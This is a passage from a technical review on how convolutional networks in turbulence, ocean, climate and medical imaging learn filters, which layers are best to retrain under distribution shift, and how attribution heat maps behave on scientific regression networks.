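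The most striking support for it is that oriented filters appear even after training on random noise, which has no contours to match. Hadji and Wildes cite this result from Linsker's 1986 work, which used a Hebbian rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. It shows that such filters can form without contours. But modern networks learn by reducing an error, so the result doesn't show that a modern classifier or closure would develop them from noise.

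Hadji and Wildes fitted a fading wave to every kernel in three image classifiers. In AlexNet, the typical error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the later ones. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to a perfect filter produces an error of 0.04. Most of the kernels that fit badly were flat or had no visible structure, apparently because training had failed. Earlier researchers had found oriented filters mainly in the early layers because they looked at the combined effect of all layers up to a given depth, whereas Hadji and Wildes looked at each layer's kernels separately.

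A good fit to the formula doesn't establish that a kernel has a direction, because the same formula can describe every type of filter found in the flow networks. If the wavenumber is zero, the fading wave becomes a smooth blob, which is a low-pass filter. At the highest wavenumbers, it becomes a high-pass filter. Fits to untrained kernels would show how easily the formula matches a grid of only nine weights, but Hadji and Wildes don't report any.

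The theory also doesn't fully explain why networks learn such waves. In the theory, networks learn them because a set of them can represent any input, but so can 25 kernels that each copy one cell of a 5 by 5 patch. Something else has to favour waves, and the statistics of the data are an obvious candidate.

*Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues, 2021) shows that a classifier's design strongly affects the filters it learns, even when the photographs stay the same. Its classifier is an ordinary network with an extra first layer, which has a single 11 by 11 kernel and is meant to imitate the relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. After training on small greyscale photographs, this kernel was round, with a centre and a surround of opposite sign, and it had a correlation of 0.94 with a standard formula for cells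 in that relay station. The next layer had 64 kernels of 7 by 7 weights, which came out close to Gabor filters. The first kernel presumably has no preferred direction because it alone has to handle contours in every direction.

The scarcity of Gabor filters in the ocean network could be due to the flow, the size of the kernels or their position in the network. In image networks, the well-known Gabor filters, or stripe detectors, are in the first layer, which acts directly on pixels and often has kernels of 7 by 7 or 11 by 11 weights. The turbulence and ocean studies examined 5 by 5 kernels in later layers, which act on the output of other kernels.

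### Comparing kernels by the billion

The largest comparison of kernels across subjects is *CNN Filter DB*, by Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), which covers 1.46 billion 3×3 kernels from 647 published networks. The networks perform 11 kinds of task, such as classification, object detection and image generation, and their training data include photographs, medical scans, seismic images and astronomical images.

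1. They divided each kernel by its largest weight, so that only its shape counted.
2. They used principal component analysis to find nine basic patterns from which one can build every kernel, ordered by how much of the variation each explains.
3. They described each kernel by the amounts of the nine patterns it contains.
4. For any two groups of kernels, they compared how these amounts were distributed, giving more weight to the patterns that explain more.

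The distributions were similar for most subjects and tasks. Among subjects, the medical networks differed most, but Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this to their many near-zero kernels, which suggests the networks were too big for their data. When layers at the same depth were compared across classifiers, the first and last layers differed most. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that the subject of the images matters little for pre-training, as long as the dataset is large and varied enough.

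The study also provides a random baseline, which the flow studies lack. In random kernels, all nine patterns explain about equal shares of the variation. Gavrikov and Keuper measure this evenness by entropy, which is about 0.95 when the shares are equal and zero when one pattern explains everything. The average over all layers in the collection was 0.69, so most trained image kernels clearly differ from random ones. One exception was the discriminators, networks that learn to tell real pictures from generated ones, whose kernels were close to random by this measure even after successful training. Applying the test to the turbulence and ocean kernels would require no new simulations, since the code for both studies is public.

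It is uncertain how far this similarity extends to flows. More than half of the 647 networks learned from ImageNet, and some subjects have only one network. The seismic and astronomical data are in the form of pictures, and the collection has no closures. Dividing by the largest weight also removes differences in strength, which is what retraining changed in many of the ocean kernels. Two networks could therefore look identical in this comparison and still differ in the property that made one of them fail.

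Newer work on image networks suggests that the exact shape of a kernel often matters little. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) starts from Babaiee and colleagues' finding that the kernels of ConvNeXt-type networks fall into eight types, and models these as smooth blobs and their derivatives. Replacing the learned kernels with these idealised ones gave almost equally good results. The two kernels in the worked example are similar to the idealised ones. The kernel that averages neighbours is a crude blob, and (−1, 2, −1) is a second derivative with its sign reversed. Finding low-pass and high-pass filters in a flow network is therefore not evidence that it has learned something specific to fluids.

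In the turbulence and ocean networks, unlike in ConvNeXt, each kernel also combines channels, so its strength determines how much one channel contributes to the next. If most of what a network has learned about its subject lies in how it combines channels, a catalogue of kernel shapes will miss it, whether the network was trained on photographs or flows. Separating the effect of the data from that of the design would require training the same network on photographs and on flows, with the same kernel sizes and an output map in both cases, and comparing both sets of kernels with those of an untrained copy.

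## Does the best layer to retrain depend on the subject or on the kind of change?

Subel and colleagues found that a shallow layer was the best one to retrain, contrary to a rule from image classification. But image classifiers break the rule too, so the contrast is weaker evidence that flows differ from photographs. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best part of a classifier to retrain can be the first layers, the middle ones or the last one, depending on how the new data differ from the old. If the same holds for the turbulence networks, they needed a new layer 2 mainly because of what changed between the two flows, and much less because they model fluids.

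### Three kinds of change in photographs

Lee and colleagues started with classifiers that had already learned from a large set of photographs, and a small labelled set from a new setting. They retrained one block of neighbouring layers, froze the rest, and repeated this for each block. For comparison, they also retrained the whole network. They sorted seven of their datasets into three groups:

- In an input-level shift, the pictures change but their labels stay correct. CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C add noise, blur, frost and similar damage to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
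- In a feature-level shift, the labels stay the same but cover new subgroups. In Entity-30, for example, the label "vegetables" covers different vegetables in the old and new data. Living-17 does the same with animals.
- In an output-level shift, the link between pictures and labels changes. CIFAR-Flip reverses the numbering of the ten labels, so 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Waterbirds and CelebA take away a misleading clue. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of the water birds appear in front of water, so a network can go by the background. In the new data, every combination of bird and background is equally common.

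The table gives the accuracy on new data, in percent.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | No retraining | All layers retrained | Best single block retrained | Position of the best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | Input | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living-17 | Feature | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
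| CIFAR-Flip | Output | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| CelebA | Output | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

The most informative comparison is between CIFAR-C and CIFAR-Flip. Both start from the same network, trained on the same photographs, so neither the subject nor the design can explain why the best layers to retrain were at opposite ends of the network. *Towards Low-Energy Adaptive Personalization for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2024) reports the same pattern for all three kinds of shift.

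The advantage over retraining everything is sometimes tiny, as on Living-17, and it depends on data being scarce. On CIFAR-C it shrank as Lee and colleagues added more examples. They expect retraining more layers to work better when data is plentiful.

The choice of layer matters even more without labels. Lee and colleagues adapted a network to a stream of damaged ImageNet pictures by training it to make more confident and consistent predictions. Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when all layers could change, but rose to 49.0% when only the first block could.

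They also tested the idea directly by adding random noise to the weights of one block of a trained network and retraining different blocks. Retraining the damaged block always restored accuracy to about 92%. With noise in the first block, retraining all layers reached 87.8%, and retraining the last layer reached only 33.7%. But when the noise was in the last layer, retraining the block before it worked as well as retraining the last layer (92.0% against 91.8%). So the best layer to retrain is a clue to where the problem is, but it doesn't prove it. The same caution applies to the turbulence networks.

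### Tissue images and satellite images

Two further datasets are closer to science. Camelyon17 contains medical images from five hospitals with different equipment and processing. FMoW contains satellite images labelled with 62 types of building or land use, and the new images come from Africa. Lee and colleagues used the same vision transformer for both, and retrained it on only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW. They ran everything with two standard procedures for adjusting weights, SGD and AdamW. The embedding layer turns patches of the picture into the numbers that later layers use.

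| Layers retrained | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 |

With SGD, retraining the embedding layer worked best for Camelyon17, and retraining the last three blocks worked best for FMoW. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the hospitals in Camelyon17 differ mainly in lighting, which is close to an input-level shift, while the regions in FMoW differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which is close to a feature-level shift. This is plausible, but they don't measure the kind of shift independently of which layers work best. Their account also fits FMoW only loosely,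 because the best block to retrain for feature-level shifts in photographs was in the middle of the network.

The differences between layer choices also depend on the training procedure. With AdamW, the Camelyon17 network was already at 96.2% before any retraining, so the choice of layers hardly mattered. On FMoW, retraining all layers made the network much worse than not retraining it, and retraining the last three blocks was still best. In a larger transformer, retraining all layers (52.9%) and retraining the last three blocks (52.4%) were about equally good. Anyone who compares layers in a single network with a single training procedure, as Subel and colleagues did, could therefore find an unusually large or small gap.

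### Why the location of the change matters

Lee and colleagues back up their experiments with two short proofs about networks with two layers. A toy network shows the idea. It takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and returns the size of the first without its sign:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(-x_1)=|x_1|$$

Relu is another name for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes relu(*x*₁) and relu(−*x*₁), and the last layer multiplies each by 1 and adds the results. For the input (3, 1), the first layer gives 3 and 0, and the network returns 3.

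Now suppose that someone swaps the two inputs but the correct answers stay the same. The input (3, 1) arrives as (1, 3), and the network returns 1 instead of 3. A new first layer that computes relu(*x*₂) and relu(−*x*₂) fixes this completely. A new last layer cannot, because the old first layer outputs 1 and 0 for both (1, 3) and (1, 5), which now need the answers 3 and 5.

Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same but every answer changes sign, so that the network should return −|*x*₁|. A new last layer that multiplies by −1 instead of 1 is enough. Changing only the first layer can't work, because the old last layer adds two numbers that are never negative, so their sum can't be negative.

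If the inputs are multiplied by an invertible matrix *A* and the correct answers stay the same, replacing the first layer's weights *B* with *BA*⁻¹ undoes the change, while retraining only the last layer may not be enough. If the inputs stay the same and every correct answer is multiplied by a number *t*, multiplying the last layer's weights by *t* is enough, while retraining only the first layer may not be.

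These proofs show what a layer could do with ideal weights, not why retraining one layer can beat retraining all of them. Lee and colleagues address that question with a theorem about a simpler network without σ. In their setup, the correct rule stays the same, but half of the new inputs point in directions that never occurred in the original training. With the right amount of new data, retraining the first layer reaches zero error, but retraining both layers doesn't.

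Retraining more layers on a few new examples can make a network worse on inputs it already handled correctly. Suppose the true rule is *y* = 2*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, and a network multiplies the inputs by the weights (1, 0), adds the results, and multiplies the sum by 2. It was trained only on inputs with *x*₂ = 0, and it gets all of those right. The first new example is (0, 1), with the answer 4. Retraining only the first layer changes its weights to (1, 2), which makes the network correct for every input. Retraining both layers in small steps gives first-layer weights of (1, 1.57) and a final multiplier of 2.54. The network then gets the new example right, since 1.57 × 2.54 is about 4, but its output for (1, 0) is now 2.54 instead of 2. The new example has *x*₁ = 0, so training on it doesn't correct this error.

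### Which kind of change did the turbulence networks face?

The turbulence cases differ from input-level shifts such as blurring, although both change the spectrum of the input. Lee and colleagues give blurring as an example of the scrambling in their first proof. A blurred dog has the same correct label as the sharp dog, so undoing the blur helps. But a flow stirred at wavenumber 4 has its own missing term Π, so a layer that turned it back into the old kind of flow, stirred at wavenumber 25, would make the network compute Π for the wrong flow.

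The theorem about new directions fits better. In Case 3, for example, the new flow has more large-scale structure than the old one, and layer 2 adapted by gaining low-pass filters. The old flow probably had some large-scale structure too, so "new directions" is only an approximation. The theorem also compares retraining the first layer with retraining the whole network. The last layer of the network it analyzes is a single number that can only rescale the output, so the theorem doesn't directly explain why layer 2 beat layer 10. Subel and colleagues never retrained the whole network, so their study doesn't include the comparison that the theorem covers.

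The outputs also changed, since the spectrum of Π differed between base and target in all three cases. This doesn't show that the turbulence cases are partly output-level shifts, because new inputs lead to new outputs even when the rule connecting them stays the same. An output-level shift is a change in the rule itself. For a closure, that would mean that the same coarse map requires a different Π in the new flow.

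Such a change is possible because a coarse map doesn't determine the small motions, as the earlier wind example showed. The closure learns the average Π for the small motions that usually accompany a given map. When the Reynolds number rises a hundredfold, as in Case 2, other small motions may become typical, and the case would then mix two kinds of shift. In the toy network, no repair to a single layer works when the inputs are swapped and the answers change sign at the same time. Yet retraining layer 2 alone worked well in Case 2. Either the rule changed little or a hidden layer in a deep network can absorb both changes, and we can't tell which from spectra alone.

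### A gravity-wave network in a warmer climate

Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations*, trained networks to imitate the formulas that a climate model uses for the drag from gravity waves. They used separate networks for waves from convection (rising moist air), weather fronts and mountains. Each network has ten hidden layers of 500 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer and no sliding kernels. They trained the networks on six simulated years of the pre-industrial climate and tested them on a climate with four times as much carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 degrees warmer. The formulas were the same in both climates, so the researchers knew that the rule the networks had to learn had not changed.

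R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. In the warmer climate, the convection network's R² fell from 0.93 to 0.79, while that of the network for fronts fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

To find out why, they measured how far each variable's extreme values lay from its average in the old climate, then divided the distance for the warm climate by the distance for the old one. A ratio near 1 means the variable hardly changed.

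| Variable | Convection network | Front network |
|---|---|---|
| East–west wind | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Temperature | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| Source of the waves | 3.62 | 1.10 |
| East–west drag (output) | 1.42 | 1.00 |

The source is the heating from convection in one network and a measure of how fronts form in the other. Of these two sources, only the heating changed a lot. The drag from convection also changed, although the formulas that produce it were the same in both climates. This confirms that a change in the distribution of outputs is not evidence that the rule changed.

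If the best layer to retrain depends on where the change occurs, it should be a shallow one here, and it was. Sun and colleagues retrained each hidden layer separately on one month of data from the warm climate, about 1% of the original amount. Retraining the first hidden layer worked best, raising R² from 0.79 to 0.91. Retraining the last layer helped only marginally, and retraining the first two together was no better than retraining the first alone. The score for the strongest 0.1% of drag values stayed lower, rising from 0.36 to 0.51, or to 0.68 when the researchers gave rare strong events more weight during retraining.

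This is good evidence that shallow layers can be the best ones to retrain in a scientific network without sliding kernels. The explanation for the turbulence network, that layer 2 gained low-pass filters, can't apply here in the same form. A simpler explanation is that the first hidden layer receives the heating directly, so retraining it can correct how the network handles the one input that changed.

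The evidence has limits, however. Sun and colleagues describe how the layers compared but give no scores for the other layers. Their work comes from the same research group as the turbulence study, and all the tests were offline. The networks imitate formulas, and real gravity waves may not follow the same rule in a warmer climate.

### New scanners and new tasks in medicine

Researchers in medical imaging had challenged the image rule before Lee and colleagues did. *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones* (Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues, 2020) used 359 head scans from MRI machines of three makers at two magnetic field strengths, six groups in all. A U-Net was trained to separate the brain from everything around it. This is a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then expands it again, so its output is a full map, as in a closure. The score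 measured how well the predicted surface of the brain matched the true one, where 1 is perfect. A network that scored 0.88 on the type of scanner it was trained on scored only 0.09 on another.

They then adapted each network to each of the other five groups, which makes 30 pairs. They retrained the first three layers, the last three (which have the same number of weights as the first three) or the whole network. With almost every amount of new data, retraining the first layers clearly beat retraining the last ones, and when labelled scans were very scarce it also beat retraining everything. The result held for a plainer U-Net and for training with rotated and mirrored images.

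Shirokikh and colleagues suggest that scanners differ mainly in image brightness, which shallow layers can correct, but a follow-up makes this explanation look too simple. In *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation*, Zakazov, Shirokikh and colleagues (2021) adjusted the brightness values of the new scans to match the old ones, without retraining. The average score fell from 0.55 for an unadapted network to 0.29, so the shift between scanners is more than a brightness difference that this adjustment can correct.

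Zakazov and colleagues also used a second network to choose, for each block, between the old weights and retrained ones. This did as well as the best fixed choice for every amount of data. It mostly retrained blocks in the shrinking half of the U-Net, but not exactly the first layers. The original version of the method, which moved networks between quite different kinds of data, mostly retrained the final layers. The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of change, since new scanners show the same brains slightly differently, while a new task needs new high-level features.

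Moving from photographs to ultrasound changes both how the images look and what objects they show. Amiri, Brooks and Rivaz (2020), in *Fine tuning U-Net for ultrasound image segmentation*, trained a U-Net to outline objects in 10,000 photographs and adapted it to 163 breast ultrasound images. Retraining the shrinking half gave an overlap score of 0.80, against 0.72 for the expanding half, although the shrinking half has only about half as many weights. They suggest the reason is speckle, a grainy pattern in ultrasound that photographs lack. When they adapted the same network to chest X-rays, retraining either half gave a score of 0.98, probably because the task was too easy to reveal a difference. They also warn that "deep" is ambiguous in a U-Net, since shortcuts connect the early layers directly to the late ones.

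*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) instead examined which copied layers help at all when a network moves from ImageNet to medical diagnosis. The networks learned to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 retinal photographs, and lung and heart conditions in chest X-rays. Copying weights from ImageNet barely improved the diagnoses. For eye disease, a ResNet-50 scored 96.7% with copied weights and 96.4% with random ones. A network about a third the size scored 96.2% either way.

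Copied weights sped up training. To find which layers were responsible, Raghu and colleagues copied the layers up to a certain depth, filled the rest with random numbers, and trained the whole network. Copying the first layer gave the largest gain in speed, and copying beyond the lowest two stages added little. This is compatible with the traditional rule, because the shallow layers were the ones worth keeping when the task was new. But the first layer's advantage depended little on ImageNet, since stripe detectors generated by a formula worked just as well. Giving random weights the same average and spread as the copied ones also produced part of the speed-up.

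Their small network, trained from scratch on retinal photographs, did not develop stripe detectors in its first layer, although its kernels were 7 by 7 and it diagnosed nearly as well as the larger networks. When the same network started with stripe detectors from ImageNet, training erased some of them. Even networks trained on photographs therefore do not always learn the first-layer filters familiar from image classifiers.

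### Where the last layer works in physics

*Pretraining a Neural Operator in Lower Dimensions* (Hemmasian and Barati Farimani, 2024) reports a physics problem where the last layer was a good choice to retrain. Scientific networks therefore don't always need new shallow layers, which weakens the case that the subject determines the best layer. A neural operator is a network that turns one field into another, such as the state of a system now into its state a moment later. The one in this paper handles the wave patterns along each axis separately, so it can be pretrained on one-dimensional problems, whose training data take much less computation to generate, and its weights can then be reused on a two-dimensional problem.

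They tested the diffusion equation, in which a pattern spreads out and fades as heat does, and the advection equation, in which a pattern moves without changing shape. In two dimensions, they compared eight choices of which weights to retrain for each equation, always leaving the input and output layers free to change.

For diffusion, retraining only the last of the four hidden layers worked as well as or better than retraining the ripple-handling weights in all four, even though the second option changed more than three times as many weights. Retraining only the first hidden layer was generally worse than training a network from scratch. For advection, retraining only the last layer was among the worst choices at the highest speed, and copying weights helped only when there were very few examples. Performance on advection seemed to depend on how many weights could change.

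Neither explanation fits this result well. The subject was physics, yet the image rule worked for diffusion. Hemmasian and Barati Farimani had expected that the rule might not suit these networks, because they keep the full resolution throughout instead of condensing the input step by step. The kind of change doesn't explain the difference either, at least not in the simple form Lee and colleagues proposed, because both experiments moved from one dimension to two with the same network design and differed only in the equation.

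### Layers chosen in advance

Most recent work on adapting large physics models doesn't compare layers at different depths. Researchers usually train one model on many systems and then adapt it to a new system, and they tend to decide in advance which weights may change, as in most of the earlier weather studies.

Sometimes researchers choose which layers to retrain for convenience. *Transferable Physics-Informed Representations via Closed-Form Head Adaptation* (2026) describes networks that learn to satisfy an equation instead of matching data. Only the final layer adapts to a new problem, because its best weights can be computed in a single step when the equation is linear. In *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026), the first and last layers start with new weights because the new tasks have different inputs and outputs. The other layers stay frozen for a short time, and then all the layers train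 together. The researchers use this procedure for every model they compare, so their results can't show whether retraining different layers would work better.

Others spread small changes over the whole network. The popular method LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and trains a compact correction to it. *PDE-Transformer* (2025) compares corrections of different sizes and describes the method as relatively unexplored for models of this kind. *F-Adapter* (2025) varies the trainable parts by frequency, which is closer to the spectral approach of Hassanzadeh's group than to the question of which layers to retrain. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) changes the training signal, adapting a model with little or no data by penalising violations of a known equation.

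Only partial comparisons exist for models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Phonon and Thermal Properties* (2026), researchers adapted such a model to 53 materials and froze the first layer, then the first two, and so on. The errors changed only slightly. Freezing the first layer, which describes the individual atoms, had the largest effect, and freezing more layers brought no further improvement. They didn't freeze layers starting from the output end, so the comparison covers only one direction. *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (2026) also includes layer freezing. One version trains only the layers that turn the model's internal description of the atoms into an energy, on the assumption that the description is already good enough.

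### Separating the subject from the change

An experiment that keeps the network and the subject fixed and changes one thing at a time could settle the question. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) have built most of such an experiment. They trained a U-Net on 254,909 simulated flows around wing sections, then adapted it to wing sections from a different family. In one version, only the shapes changed. In the other, the simulations also modelled where the smooth flow near the surface becomes turbulent, so the physics changed too. The ranges of speed, angle and Reynolds number were the same throughout.

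Before retraining, the network predicted lift on both targets barely better than a guess of zero would. After retraining on 1,000 new examples, it matched a new network trained on 3.25 times as many when only the shapes had changed, and on 2.58 times as many when the physics had changed too. With 5,000 new examples, the ratio was 1.56 for changed shapes and 1.86 for changed shapes and physics. How much the old network helps therefore depends on both the kind of change and the amount of new data, and changing the physics too does not always make it help less.

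For the case where only the shapes changed, Pochinapeddi and colleagues also froze all the original weights and trained only a small added component with 5% as many weights. This gave 83% of the benefit of retraining the whole network. The same component on a frozen network with random weights did much worse than training from scratch, so most of the benefit came from what the network had already learned. But this experiment compares retraining the whole network with training only an added component, and it used a single draw of the data.

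One could easily repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison on this network by retraining each block separately for both targets. If the best block stayed the same when the physics changed, the kind of change would matter less than they claim, at least for flows. A sharper test would give the turbulence networks the same flows but require a different output, such as the rate at which energy passes to the unresolved eddies instead of Π. Lee and colleagues' account predicts that retraining a deep layer would then work best.

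Their study also offers a way to choose layers with a single retraining run instead of a full search. For each set of weights, they divide the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the new data push on those weights, by the size of the weights. Sets with a larger ratio then learn faster. Across the seven photograph datasets, this did at least as well as ordinary retraining of all layers, but on CIFAR-Flip it reached only 87.7%, against 93.8% for retraining the best block. Unlike the loss landscapes in the turbulence study, which follow random directions, the ratio uses the direction in which retraining would start to move the weights. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) applies a related idea to models that control robots, using a diagnostic to set how much each region of the network may change and freezing the rest. Computing such a ratio for the turbulence networks, to check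 whether it singles out layer 2, would need no new simulations.

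## Do heat maps made for classifiers work on scientific networks?

Heat maps explain one output at a time, whereas retraining tests and filter analysis examine the inside of a network. Heat maps are hard to check on scientific networks because a map of sea temperatures, unlike a photo of a dog, has no labelled object that the bright area should cover. Researchers have now run several tests that check heat maps against physics or an answer built into the test. The formulas carry over to scientific networks without much trouble, but the ways people learned to read the maps often don't.

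### How the methods score an input

Take the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (3, 2), where the output is 6.

The gradient, also called saliency, measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Here it is 2 for *x*₁ and 3 for *x*₂. Because these numbers are sensitivities, they need not add up to 6.

Input times gradient multiplies each input's value by its gradient, which gives 6 for each of the two inputs. The sum is 12, twice the output. The method is exact for a weighted sum, whose slope is the same everywhere, but the slope of a product changes as the inputs change.

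Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

- From the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (3α, 2α). The gradient for *x*₁ is 2α, which averages 1, and *x*₁ has moved by 3, so its score is 3. The gradient for *x*₂ averages 1.5 and *x*₂ has moved by 2, so its score is also 3.
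- From the baseline (1, 1), the line runs through (1 + 2α, 1 + α). The gradient for *x*₁ averages 1.5 over a distance of 2, which gives 3. The gradient for *x*₂ averages 2 over a distance of 1, which gives 2.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. They add up to 6 with the first baseline and to 5 with (1, 1), where *f* is 1.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes. For *x*₁*x*₂ at (3, 2) with the baseline (1, 1), switching *x*₁ first takes the output from 1 to 3 to 6, and switching *x*₂ first takes it from 1 to 2 to 6. So *x*₁ adds 2 or 4, which averages 3, and *x*₂ adds 3 or 1, which averages 2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here, but the two methods can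 differ. For *x*₁²*x*₂ at (3, 2) with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 12 and 6, while SHAP gives 9 and 9. Exact SHAP scores need a calculation for every subset of the inputs, so for large networks people use approximations such as Deep SHAP.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit passes its score *R* to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions *z*:

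$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

If a unit receives +6 and −2 and outputs 4, this basic rule assigns the inputs scores of 6 and −2. A popular variant called α1β0 counts only positive contributions and assigns 4 and 0. In networks that use σ, like the turbulence closure, the basic rule gives the same scores as input times gradient.

### A predicted quantity needs a baseline

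A classifier's labels supply the contrast for an explanation, such as why the network chose "dog" and not "cat". A network that predicts 15.4 degrees has no alternative label, so someone has to choose a value to compare the prediction with. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that even a plain weighted sum needs such a baseline. The contribution of an input *x* with weight *w* is *w* times the difference between *x* and its baseline, which equals *wx* when the baseline is zero.

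They trained a small network on simulated climates from 1850 to 2100. The network takes a 10,512-cell map of one year's temperatures and predicts that year's global temperature averaged over many simulations. The averaging removes natural ups and downs and leaves the warming signal. The network's average error was 0.068 degrees. They then explained one prediction, 15.4 degrees for a simulated 2022, relative to each of four baselines.

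| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55° south and 55° north |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

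The Himalayas matter a lot when 2022 is compared with the nineteenth century, but very little when it is compared with a planet at zero degrees. None of the four maps is the correct one. The comparison with 2025 is perhaps the most informative. That simulated year had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the scores there were low, which suggests that the network had learned to discount natural variability. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave nearly identical maps whenever the baseline was the same, probably because the network is small and close to linear.

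The zero baseline is common because of photographs, where zero usually means a black background. For temperature, the meaning of zero depends on the units. Suppose an output is twice the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 0 °C, input times gradient gives the temperature a score of 0. If the input is in kelvin, the same output is twice the temperature minus 546.3, and the score becomes 546.3 even though the prediction hasn't changed.

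Heat maps are harder to use for networks that predict whole fields, because each of the thousands of outputs has its own map. Researchers usually pick one number to explain, such as the average wind in a region, or sum the absolute values of the scores over all outputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that summing absolute values discards the signs, which often matter in physics because a forecast reflects a balance of opposing effects.

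### Tests with a built-in answer

People tend to trust a heat map that looks sensible, but the network may have used other parts of the input. To avoid this problem, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built a test case in which they knew how much each input contributed to the output, described in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*.

1. They generated a million artificial maps of sea temperature, each with 458 cells. The values are deviations from normal, and neighbouring cells vary together as they do in the real ocean.
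2. They gave each cell its own function, a line with five random kinks that passes through zero.
3. The correct output is the sum of the 458 function values, so a cell's true contribution, measured from a zero baseline, is its own function value.
4. They trained a network with six fully connected hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. It explained over 99% of the variation in the output, against 65% for a linear model.
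5. They compared each method's heat maps with the true contributions on the other 100,000 maps.

The gradient maps had an average correlation of almost zero with the true contributions. A cell with a slope of +2 that is one degree colder than normal contributes −2, but its gradient is +2. Deviations from normal are negative about as often as positive, so the gradient has the wrong sign about half the time. I would not call this a defect, since the gradient correctly measures the slope, but anyone who reads a gradient map as a map of contributions will be badly misled.

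Mamalakis and colleagues then studied convolutional networks in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022). Their network takes a picture of circular and square frames and predicts which shape covers more pixels. If the squares cover more, their pixels count for the answer and the circles' pixels count against it. The network was right more than 99% of the time. The table gives correlations with the truth. For sea temperature, these are averages over the test maps, and for the frames, they come from example pictures.

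| Method | Sea temperatures, fully connected network | Frames, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients, basic LRP | About 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | Not tested | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP with the α1β0 rule | Lower than basic LRP | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LRP with α1β0 in convolutional layers and the basic rule elsewhere | Not tested | 0.8 to 0.9 |

The α1β0 rule failed because every share it passes back is positive, which gives every input the same sign as the output. It therefore marked both circles and squares as evidence for whichever shape the network predicted. Basic LRP dropped from the top group to the middle because gradients in deep networks become noisy from one pixel to the next, a problem called gradient shattering. The ranking of methods on one network design is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

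In another test, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer so that all predictions stayed the same. The frames, previously coded as 1, were now coded as 0. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and most LRP rules gave the bodies of the frames no score and highlighted only their outlines. Deep SHAP's maps hardly changed.

The same problems appeared with climate data. A deeper network classified whether there were zero, one, or at least two atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. The maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP were too noisy to interpret. Deep SHAP and the mixed LRP rule highlighted winds along the rivers that experts had marked. This agreement with the experts is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the maps are correct, because the network was right only 62% of the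 time and nobody knows how much each input truly contributed.

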